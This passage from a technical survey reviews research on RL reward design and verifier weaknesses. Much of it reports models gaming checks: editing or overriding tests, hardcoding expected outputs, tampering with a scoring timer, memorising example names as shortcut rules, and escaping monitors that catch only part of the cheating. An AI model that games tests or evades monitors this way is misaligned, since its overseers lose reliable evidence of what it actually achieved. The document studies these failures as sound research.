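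To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave the colours and other attributes alone, and apply the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't because the names have changed. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails after it.

GPT-5-mini produced both more shortcuts and more genuine solutions at higher reasoning effort. On 1,000 tasks, it produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, the share with a genuine rule rose from 8% at low effort to 23% at medium and 44% at high.

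The results for that hardest quarter (250 tasks) allow a rough test of the prediction about difficulty. The counts of genuine rules below come from rounded percentages.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Shortcuts among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 110 | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 184 | 96% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 5 | 0 | 0% |

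Within the GPT-5 family, shortcuts make up most passing answers when genuine rules are rare, much as in the worked example. GPT-5-nano's share of shortcuts also rose with task difficulty, from about 17% of its passing answers in the second-easiest quarter of tasks to 96% in the hardest. But Olmo-3 32B, an open model, was as weak on the hard tasks as Olmo-3.1 and produced no shortcuts. Harder tasks don't lead a model to use an exploit if its starting probability of doing so is close to zero.

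Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the others produced any. Two things weaken this comparison. OpenAI doesn't publish its training details, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of its models had RLVR, and two Olmo-3 models that certainly had it produced no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

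A controlled comparison by Helff and colleagues is better evidence. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice for about 500 steps, changing only whether the reward included the renaming test. With the ordinary verifier, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming test in the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The comparison covers only one run with each verifier, on one kind of puzzle.

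The renaming test rules out a list of the eastbound trains' names, but other rules that memorize the examples can still pass. For example, a long rule that describes each eastbound train by its complete set of cars would pass, yet it would be hardly more useful than the list of names for classifying a new train.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

An exploit is usually hard to tell from a real solution on a coding task, because both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming exercises, and from SWE-bench Verified, and alters the tests to contradict the task description. The "one-off" variant changes the expected result of one test. The "conflicting" variant adds a copy of a test with a different expected result,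 so that the tests also contradict each other. The model's instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so any pass meant that the model had broken the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some of the passing programs came with edited tests, and others contained code that recognised the tested cases. Zhong and colleagues tested models from 2025 that have since been replaced, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

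The pass rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with the loosest wording to 1% with the strictest. The loosest wording asked for a program that matched the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass under it is only weak evidence of a tendency to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a way to flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's barely changed. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for all models, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

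Models were more likely to pass the impossible version of an easy SWE-bench task than of a hard one, which appears to contradict the prediction that gaming increases with difficulty. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a large codebase even to cheat in it. No honest solution can pass these tasks, so the pass rate measures only how likely an exploit is. Exploits became rarer as tasks got harder, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. Gaming therefore increases with difficulty only if the chance of an honest solution falls faster than the chance of an exploit. The exploit of naming the trains in a list is equally easy in every puzzle, which may be why Helff and colleagues saw gaming rise so steeply with difficulty.

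An agent can also target the scoring system itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that models such as o3 had tampered with a timing function to trick the scoring program, according to Zhong and colleagues.

### Exploits learned by imitation

Countdown-Code shows how a model can learn an exploit before reinforcement learning starts. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by altering either file. A separate program, which training never uses, checks whether the answer solves the original puzzle. This let Khalifa and colleagues measure both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly.

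When eight small open models were first trained on the tests alone, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. That is little cheating for a reward with such an obvious flaw, and it fits the calculation if those six rarely produced the exploit before training.

Khalifa and colleagues had models imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they kept only solutions that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being prompted to cheat. The filter could not remove them because a successful cheat passes the tests. After imitation, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, several began to cheat within 100 steps, including some that had not cheated before, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.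 When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the same training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Filtering alone does not explain this. A policy that only kept the proportions of its imitation data would cheat in about 1% of its passing answers, perhaps more on puzzles it could rarely solve. Filtering also could not reduce the number of correct solutions, yet that number fell in some runs as cheating spread. Khalifa and colleagues describe these models as abandoning solutions they had been able to find. An exploit that works on every puzzle can spread from the puzzles where it helped to those the model could solve without it.

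Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after imitating the same data, and several smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles. In a separate experiment with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the amount of imitation data, raised the share of cheating examples in it to 5%, 10% and 20%, and found that cheating started earlier as the share rose.

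Models that had learned to cheat on the puzzles also cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, an LLM judge flagged 38% as cheating, up from 3% before any of this training. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. The model had overridden the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected results into its solutions. Khalifa and colleagues infer that it had learned a general tendency to exploit tests. That is plausible, but two related coding tasks are weak evidence for such a general tendency.

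### Imperfect verifiers that do little harm

Several studies have found that RLVR tolerates a good deal of verifier error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped a verifier's verdicts at random. According to Li and colleagues, models trained with up to 20% noise of this kind finished within one point of models trained without it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, puts the tolerable level in the same study at 15%. Rad and colleagues (2026) found that noise slows training but doesn't change the final result, as long as the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ from the first section is positive.

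Random noise in the reward is easy to handle because a wrong program that passes by luck on one attempt will probably fail on the next, so no particular wrong program gains much reward. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, and so keeps rewarding that program. When Egashira and colleagues (2026) built persistent verifier errors into arithmetic tasks, the results ranged from slow learning to collapse, depending more on which errors the verifier made than on how many.

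Zhang tested persistent errors in a real test suite. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on the same 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a larger set, about 105 per task. Zhang repeated each run five times from different random starting points and scored every model on new tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

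The copy of the model trained with weak tests collected 8.4 points more reward during training than the other copy, but finished only 0.2 points behind it on new tasks. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance for calling the harm negligible. At both the start and the end of training, about 15% of its rewarded programs were false positives, meaning incorrect programs that passed the tests.

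Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged that 48% were actually wrong programs. In most of the rest, the larger test set or its inputs were at fault. On the tasks where the original tests were weakest, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang found no sign of programs built to deceive the tests. Zhang infers that training selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones. The filter in the calculation behaves the same way, although these runs had no KL penalty.

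Two other small models gave similar training results, but 400 steps on short exercises is a mild test. In the controlled run by Helff and colleagues, the exploit appeared only around step 250, in a model more than four times the size. Zhang's model also had nothing to tamper with because it could only write a program, whereas the models in Countdown-Code could edit the test.

### One exploit for many tasks

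Li and colleagues suggest that the experiments disagree because they differ in how many tasks accept the same exploit. To test this, they trained a network on 64 single-digit multiplications. The network had about 100,000 parameters, few enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the number of false positives was the same in every condition.

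Suppose the verifier accepts "07" only for 3 × 4. Whenever the network answers "07" to one of the other 63 problems, the update lowers the probability of that answer. Because the network uses the same parameters for every problem, "07" also becomes less likely for 3 × 4. If the verifier accepts "07" for every problem, nothing lowers its probability, and each time it passes on one problem it becomes more likely on the others.

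Before training, about 13% of what the verifier would accept was wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the network ended up 97.4% accurate. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84.0%. Giving each problem its own copy of the network almost entirely removed the difference, which is good evidence that shared parameters cause it.

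The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the condition with one shared wrong answer, the ten repeats ended between 2% and 56%, half of them below the starting 13%. With the learning rate tripled, all ten ended above 13%, by an average of 60 percentage points. With DeepSeek's algorithm, which learns from sampled groups, the average rise was 66 percentage points.

Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that each removed the same number of false positives. One stopped the verifier from accepting a wrong answer that all the problems shared, and the other stopped it from accepting scattered wrong answers. The network was 8 points more accurate after the first repair than after the second at the lower learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. The reward was almost the same in every case, so a trainer wouldn't have noticed the difference.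 If this carries over to language models, the number of errors a verifier makes is a poor guide to how those errors will affect training.

A stronger KL penalty stops a shared exploit from spreading by pulling the policy back towards its starting proportions, but this also preserves scattered errors that training would have removed. When the wrong answers were scattered, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

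The explanation fits the larger experiments reasonably well. In Zhang's study, the weak tests accept different wrong programs for different tasks, and exploits didn't become more common. In Countdown-Code, overriding the test works on every puzzle, and that exploit spread. The list of train names also works on every task, though Li and colleagues don't discuss it in these terms. But the fit isn't exact, because sharing should have made Zhang's false positives rarer, and they stayed level. Li and colleagues present the reconciliation as a hypothesis and haven't measured the relevant quantities in a real language model.

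### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, is more pessimistic. It claims that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. Its main evidence on reward hacking comes from training a coding agent to repair software, with the tests as the reward.

The team reviewed logs of the agent's attempts. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests or scoring scripts passed less often than average, because the team had already made such tampering less useful. The agent looked up an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall. A copied repair can be correct, so these passes needn't be errors in the tests, but they aren't evidence that the agent can repair software.

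Tests on the finished program can't show where it came from, so the team added a monitor that reads the whole log and penalises suspicious steps. A reviewing agent read a sample of recent attempts at intervals during training and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. The team then compared policies trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. With the monitor, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell on average from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone choosing by test results alone would have picked the policy that cheated more.

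However, the same monitor supplied the penalties and counted the results, so a policy that had learned a trick missing from the monitor's list would appear clean. This is plausible because Zhong and colleagues' LLM monitors caught only 42–65% of the cheating on impossible SWE-bench tasks. Their monitors were different, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but an independent audit would make the 60.5% much more convincing.

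The comparison also doesn't test the claim about fixed rewards. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high while clean passes fell sharply late in training, so this particular reward failed. To show that a fixed monitor also fails, the team would have to freeze one, train increasingly capable policies against it, and have someone else count the exploits.

The claim is false if taken literally. The program that measured true reward in Countdown-Code checks that an expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target, so no policy, however capable, can pass it with a wrong expression. Lean's kernel checks proofs of a fixed statement in the same way. Both guarantees assume that the policy can't interfere with the checker, and Rajan's example of a disabled kernel check shows that ensuring this takes care. The claim is much more plausible for rewards that stand in for something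 the designer hasn't fully specified, as most tests do.

A more capable policy does not always game a fixed check more often. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts on the train puzzles, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano produced 368. On the impossible tasks, more capable models generally gamed the check more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The calculation suggests that the trend could go either way because a more capable policy may be more likely to find an exploit but is also more likely to find an honest solution, and the share of its passes that come from exploits depends on both.

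The Qwen Team's claim covers a second kind of failure, in which the reward stops being informative. A policy that passes every task stops learning even with a perfect verifier, and it needs harder tasks rather than a new verifier. But if the verifier has exploits that stay easy as the tasks get harder, exploits are most likely to outnumber honest solutions on the harder tasks.

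## Checking answers against a reference outside code and mathematics

Medicine, law and business have exam questions with known answers, and a trainer can use these much as RLVR uses competition mathematics, even though no program can check a diagnosis or a legal argument by running it. The hard part is deciding whether the policy's answer agrees with the reference. Researchers have tried using fixed rules, a second model that compares the answers, and the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning.

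### Comparing by rules

A rule-based matcher, the kind of program that RLVR uses for mathematics, can use algebra software to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but it has no such help with ordinary wording. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example from physics. Asked how much work it takes to push a box one metre across a rough floor, a model answered 4.9 N·m. The matcher rejected this, although it equals the reference answer of 4.9 J. The matcher also rejected correct equations for a line in space because the answer left out "x =", "y =" and "z =".

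Ma and colleagues measured how common this is using 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The matcher accepted 22.2%. It did worst on lists and free text, and it could fail even on multiple-choice questions if the model wrote out an option instead of giving its letter.

These rejections depend on wording, so a policy can raise its reward by learning the wording that the matcher accepts. Random rejections would only slow learning, but with these, more training data may make the policy worse. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with rule-based rewards on college exam questions. When they increased the training set from 20,000 questions to 100,000, the policy's accuracy on new questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. When a model compared the answers instead, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. Su and colleagues attribute the fall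 to the rigidity of the rules. The rules were the same at every training set size, so the policy was presumably learning to satisfy them at the expense of good answers.

### A second model that compares answers

Ma and colleagues replaced the matcher with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. It receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, writes a brief comparison, and ends with "true" or "false". This task is much easier than grading an answer without a key. For example, matching 4.9 N·m to 4.9 J requires only knowing how the units relate. The model accepted 78.7% of the 50,000 answers.

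The training questions came from about 5 million items that other researchers had collected from educational websites and forums. Ma and colleagues went back to the original pages, dropped questions without a human-written answer, and had a Gemini model pick out those with short, checkable answers. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash try each question eight times, and discarded the questions it always got right, which were too easy, and those it never got right, which were likely to be faulty. About 230,000 questions remained, in fields including physics, finance and the humanities.

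After training on them, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in fields from law to physics. It also rose from 26.7% to 34.2% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 75.5% in mathematics, from 46.6% to 57.8% in health and from 55.4% to 66.2% in business, but only from 25.5% to 32.1% in law.

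Su and colleagues also use a comparing model, but they take its confidence as the reward. The grader reads the question, the reference and the last line of the policy's output, and must answer 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. If it gives these two answers the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$, the reward is

$$r=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}.$$

For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "1" and 0.2 for "0" give a reward of 0.75. This reward measures how sure the grader is that the answers match. Su and colleagues recommend it for answers that are partly right, but a half-right answer that the grader confidently rejects gets almost no reward.

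Su and colleagues took their questions from ExamQA, a Chinese collection of 638,000 college exam questions in which medicine, law and economics are among the most common subjects. They removed the wrong options, so that the policy had to produce the answer itself, and had a model translate the questions into English. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training. It reached 24.2% with rule-based rewards, 27.3% when their 7-billion-parameter grader gave only 1 or 0, and 31.2% with graded scores.

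One weakness of this comparison is that the 7-billion-parameter grader learned from the verdicts of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also scored the final test. Any mistaken preference the grader picked up from the larger model would therefore count as an improvement. People who checked 500 of the larger model's verdicts mostly agreed with them, so this probably doesn't account for the whole gain. But the grader's advantage over rules was smaller on benchmarks from other sources. With one training algorithm, it was 3.7 points on ExamQA, 2.3 on general benchmarks and 1.0 on mathematics.

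The choice of grader can also matter a great deal. When Su and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model without special training as the grader, the policy's accuracy fell from 15.0% to 10.9% with one algorithm and to 0.3% with another. They suggest that small models give correct answers too low a probability. Low rewards alone should leave a policy roughly where it started, so something else probably went wrong too. With the same grader and DeepSeek's algorithm, the policy reached 27.1%.

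### Using the probability of the reference answer

The third approach needs no second model. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, the policy writes its reasoning and stops before the answer. The trainer inserts the reference answer at that point and calculates how probable the policy finds it. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and reference answer $y^*$, the reward is

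$$R(z)=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z).$$

Suppose the question is whether a contract is enforceable, and the reference answer is "No". One chain of reasoning states that a required signature is missing, and the policy then gives "No" a probability of 0.9. A second chain doesn't mention the missing signature, and the probability is 0.2. VeriFree uses these probabilities as rewards and calculates each chain's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other chains, which gives +0.7 for the first and −0.7 for the second. The update makes the first chain more likely and the second less likely. It also makes "No" more likely after both chains, with a weight of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the policy learns less from giving the right answer after bad reasoning.

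With ordinary answer checking, the policy would write an answer after each chain and get a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. In 72% of cases, only the first answer would be right, and the advantages would be +1 for the first chain and −1 for the second. In 26% of cases, both would be right or both wrong, and the policy would learn nothing. In the remaining 2%, only the second would be right, and the update would favour the worse chain. The first chain's average advantage is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.7, which is what VeriFree gives it every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates are never noisier than those from ordinary checking.

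The two objectives are equal only if exactly one string of text counts as correct. In that case, the chance that a sampled answer passes is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z),$$

because every term except the one for $y^*$ is zero. If several strings are correct, a good verifier accepts all of them, whereas VeriFree counts only the reference. Suppose the reference is 8/5, and after some piece of reasoning the policy would write "1.6" with probability 0.9 and "8/5" with probability 0.05. It would be right 95% of the time and earn a reward of 0.05. When Zhou and colleagues gave VeriFree several accepted forms of each answer to a set of mathematics problems, its scores improved slightly.

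Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, on about 61,000 questions from General-Reasoner's collection, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). Its score rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.0% to 38.0% on SuperGPQA. When General-Reasoner's verifier supplied the reward instead, the model reached 65.9% and 37.1%.

Long answers are a problem for VeriFree because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a policy gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.35. RLPR, a related method from 2025, instead rewards the average token probability, which is 0.9 here. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with RLPR on 77,700 non-mathematical questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score from 45.3% to 56.0%, compared with 53.8% for VeriFree.

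But an average can be high even when the policy gives a crucial word a low probability. Suppose the reference answer is "The contract is not enforceable", and count each word as a token. A chain of reasoning that leads to the opposite conclusion might give "not" a probability of 0.01 and the other four words 0.99 each. RLPR, which averages these probabilities, would give a reward of 0.79, while VeriFree, which multiplies them, would give about 0.01. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Reasoning Models* that an average like this can reward empty or trivial reasoning, because the easy words are probable whatever the policy writes before them. When they ran RLPR on two Llama models, the reasoning became short and repetitive. Their alternative gives more weight to words that the policy finds hard to predict, and the reasoning of models trained with it stayed long and varied.

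Neither VeriFree nor RLPR looks at the answer that the policy would actually have given. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use that answer without needing a model to compare it. Their method, CER, samples several chains of reasoning $z_1,\dots,z_M$ for the same question and rewards an answer $y$ with

$$\rho(y,y^*)\approx\frac{\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_j)}.$$

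This is the average probability of the reference answer, with each chain weighted by how likely it is to lead to $y$. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the reference. The rewards below are calculated from the two chains about the contract and invented probabilities for other answers.

| Answer | Probability after first chain | Probability after second chain | CER |
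|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| "It is not enforceable" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The reworded answer earns as much as the reference, although nobody told the system that they mean the same. But "Yes" still earns 0.25. Similarly, in an example from Xiao and colleagues, CER gave 0.752 to the correct answer to a counting problem, 14, and 0.313 to 13. They describe the 0.313 as credit for being numerically close, but 13 is wrong.

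Xiao and colleagues prove that CER has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so rewordings would gain nothing from CER if training followed that expectation exactly. They do gain in practice because each update treats the reward as a fixed number, even though it also depends on the policy. After training on 50,000 university-level questions from outside mathematics, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 51.9% to 69.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 27.0% to 38.4% on SuperGPQA.

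### How much a better comparison adds

All of these methods improve greatly on the untrained model. Their advantage over a simpler reward is much smaller, as their MMLU-Pro scores show.

| Method and source | Base model | Before | After | Another reward in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-Reasoner, short run (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 60.1 | 58.1 (rules) |
| Graded scores (Su and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 50.0 | 45.9 (rules) |
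| VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 (General-Reasoner's verifier) |
| RLPR (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 56.0 | 55.1 (rules) |
| CER (Xiao and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 51.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 (rules) |

Even exact matching, the crudest comparison, works well as a reward. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 42.0% to 62.9%, and CER added only 0.9 points to that. Part of the improvement probably isn't better reasoning, because a policy can gain several points just by learning to finish with an answer in the expected form. Three papers report scores of 42.0%, 47.2% and 51.6% for the untrained model on this benchmark, so its score depends heavily on how researchers prompt it and extract its answers.

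MMLU-Pro may also understate the value of a good comparison, because its questions are multiple-choice and a model that picks from a list doesn't have to word its own answer. Zhou and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to check. On ExamQA, where the model writes its own answer, graded scores beat rules by 7 points with the best-performing algorithm.

The ranking of the methods is unsettled, because each one tends to score best in its inventors' own paper. VeriFree scored 1.3 points higher than General-Reasoner's verifier on Qwen3-8B when Zhou and colleagues compared them, but 1.9 points lower when Xiao and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues tested VeriFree and RLPR on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where they averaged 35.2 and 35.7 over nine benchmarks, slightly below the 36.4 of a model trained to imitate the reference answers. On an 8-billion-parameter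 model, both methods did better than imitation. Wang and colleagues were a competing group using their own implementations, and they used general question-and-answer data, whereas VeriFree's inventors had kept only very short answers.

### Questions with several good answers

All of these rewards treat the reference as the only good answer, apart from differences in wording. If a question asks for a drug to treat an infection and three would work, the reference may name only one. A matcher rejects the other two, and a comparing model that works correctly should too, since they are not equivalent to the reference. VeriFree and RLPR train the policy to name the drug in the reference.

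Huang and colleagues call this overfitting to the reference and propose a correction, DARL. It starts from RLPR's reward, written here as $r(y^*)$ for the reference and $r(y)$ for the policy's own answer, and calculates the gap $\Delta r=\max(r(y^*)-r(y),\,0)$. The new reward is

$$\bar r=\alpha\,r(y^*)+\beta\,\Delta r\quad\text{if } \Delta r\le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma},$$

and only the first term if the gap is larger. The policy thus earns a bonus for an answer that it finds slightly less probable than the reference. Huang and colleagues reason that if both answers are about equally likely after the same reasoning, they are probably both right. That often holds for rewordings, but it fails when the policy is undecided. If it gives "No" a probability of 0.52 and "Yes" 0.48, the gap is small enough to earn the bonus for "Yes".

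With the default settings ($\alpha=0.99$, $\beta=0.01$, $\gamma=10$), the bonus cannot exceed 0.001. It may still affect training, because DeepSeek's algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within a group and so magnifies tiny differences when the rewards are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues report that DARL beats RLPR by an average of 1.3 points on six reasoning benchmarks and 9.5 points on seven others, which cover logic puzzles, code and writing. However, on three of those seven, about two-thirds of the difference must have a cause other than the bonus. RLPR averaged 52.8 on these three and DARL 62.6, but DARL with the bonus switched off, which should amount to RLPR, averaged 59.2.

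DARL gave more probability than RLPR to rewordings of the reference answers, which was one of its aims. But if a reference answer names one drug, the reward cannot distinguish a different drug that also works from one that doesn't.

### What the reference cannot settle

A match with the reference is weak evidence of sound reasoning. General-Reasoner's verifier checks only the short answer, and Su and colleagues' grader checks only the last line. VeriFree does score the reasoning, but only by how probable it makes the reference answer. Suppose the question is whether a contract is enforceable and the reference answer is "No". An argument that the contract is unenforceable because it was signed on a Tuesday gets the same reward as one that points to a missing signature if both lead the policy to give "No" a probability of 0.9. Correct guesses are also more common when there are few possible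 answers. A policy that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, whereas a guess at a numerical answer in a mathematics competition is almost always wrong.

Models that compare answers with a reference carry a further risk, because their input includes text that the policy wrote. The policy might learn to produce outputs that contain no answer but that the verifier marks as correct, such as a stray symbol or a stock opening like "Let's work through this step by step". Such an output could pass on every question, and exploits that work on many tasks are the most likely to spread. The 78.7% acceptance rate for General-Reasoner's verifier doesn't measure resistance to these exploits, because Ma and colleagues tested it only on answers that Gemini had judged correct. A verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Su and colleagues trained their grader on answers from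 a policy during reinforcement learning, which should make it more robust, but only to the kinds of output that this policy produced. VeriFree and RLPR avoid the problem because they don't use the policy's answer, but the runs by Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy may learn to write empty reasoning instead.

The most basic limit is that somebody must already know the answer, and it must be short. Ma and colleagues kept fewer than 5% of the items they started with. Their filter also removed every question that Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on all eight attempts, including any sound questions that were too hard for it. Su and colleagues found that automated graders agreed closely with people on reference answers of about four words and on mathematics answers of 30 to 50 words. They leave longer and more complex answers to future work.

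Within those limits, a trainer can check answers to closed questions in almost any subject that has exams, a much wider range than code and mathematics. For example, a trainer can use a reference to check an answer about whether an unsigned contract is enforceable. No answer key exists for whether a particular client should sue over the contract or renegotiate it, because that depends on how a lawyer weighs the costs, the evidence and what the client wants.

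## Judging reasoning when there is no reference answer

Two lawyers can often agree on whether a piece of advice about suing over a contract is good or bad, even though no answer key exists. The same is true of essays, research plans, website designs and proofs written in ordinary prose. To train a policy on such work, a developer needs either a judgment of each output or a measurement of what happened afterwards. People are too slow to grade every output of a training run, so a model usually does the judging.

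*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls a model that grades reasoning a "judge" and reserves "verifier" for checks with a soundness guarantee. It ranks formal proof checkers highest among the available signals and a model's assessment of its own work lowest.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model gives each reply a number $r$. From people's choices between pairs of replies, it learns to make the difference between the two numbers predict the choice:

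$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one letter of advice scores 2 and another scores 1, a preference model predicts that people would choose the first 73% of the time. Its training data doesn't include the raters' reasons, so the score reflects whatever influenced their choices, including length and a confident tone. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing answer over a correct one.

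Optimising against such a score helps at first and can then do harm. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then drew $n$ answers from a language model and kept the one that a smaller reward model scored highest. As $n$ grew, the true reward followed the curve

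$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is again the divergence from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ describes how well the score tracks quality at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly that relationship breaks down. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$. By $d=10$ the whole gain is gone, although the smaller model's score has kept rising.

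When picking the best of $n$ answers, KL is about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching $d=5$ would take some 200 billion answers. With these constants, picking the best of any realistic number of answers always helps. With $\beta=0.4$, the gain peaks at about 12 answers and disappears by about 1,400. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models with more training data tolerated more optimisation. Today's judges are far more capable than the reward models of 2022, which might suggest that the problem has mostly gone away.

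### Judges that accept plausible answers

Zhou tested what an LLM judge responds to by using GSM8K word problems and hiding their known answers from both the judge and the policy. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answered the problems with its reasoning mode off, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted.

After two rounds of rewarding answers that the judge accepted, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were right, the same as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so using its verdicts as the reward must have caused the inflation.

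Other models, which had taken no part in the training, also accepted more of the new wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Judges from all three families together | 44% | 55% |

The last row tests an ensemble of three judges. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating better grading criteria, lists ensembles of reward models among the usual defences against over-optimisation. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent ($0.65\times0.48\times0.76$). All of them seem to respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a wrong answer that is plausible enough passes all three. When Zhou trained the policy to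 satisfy the three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

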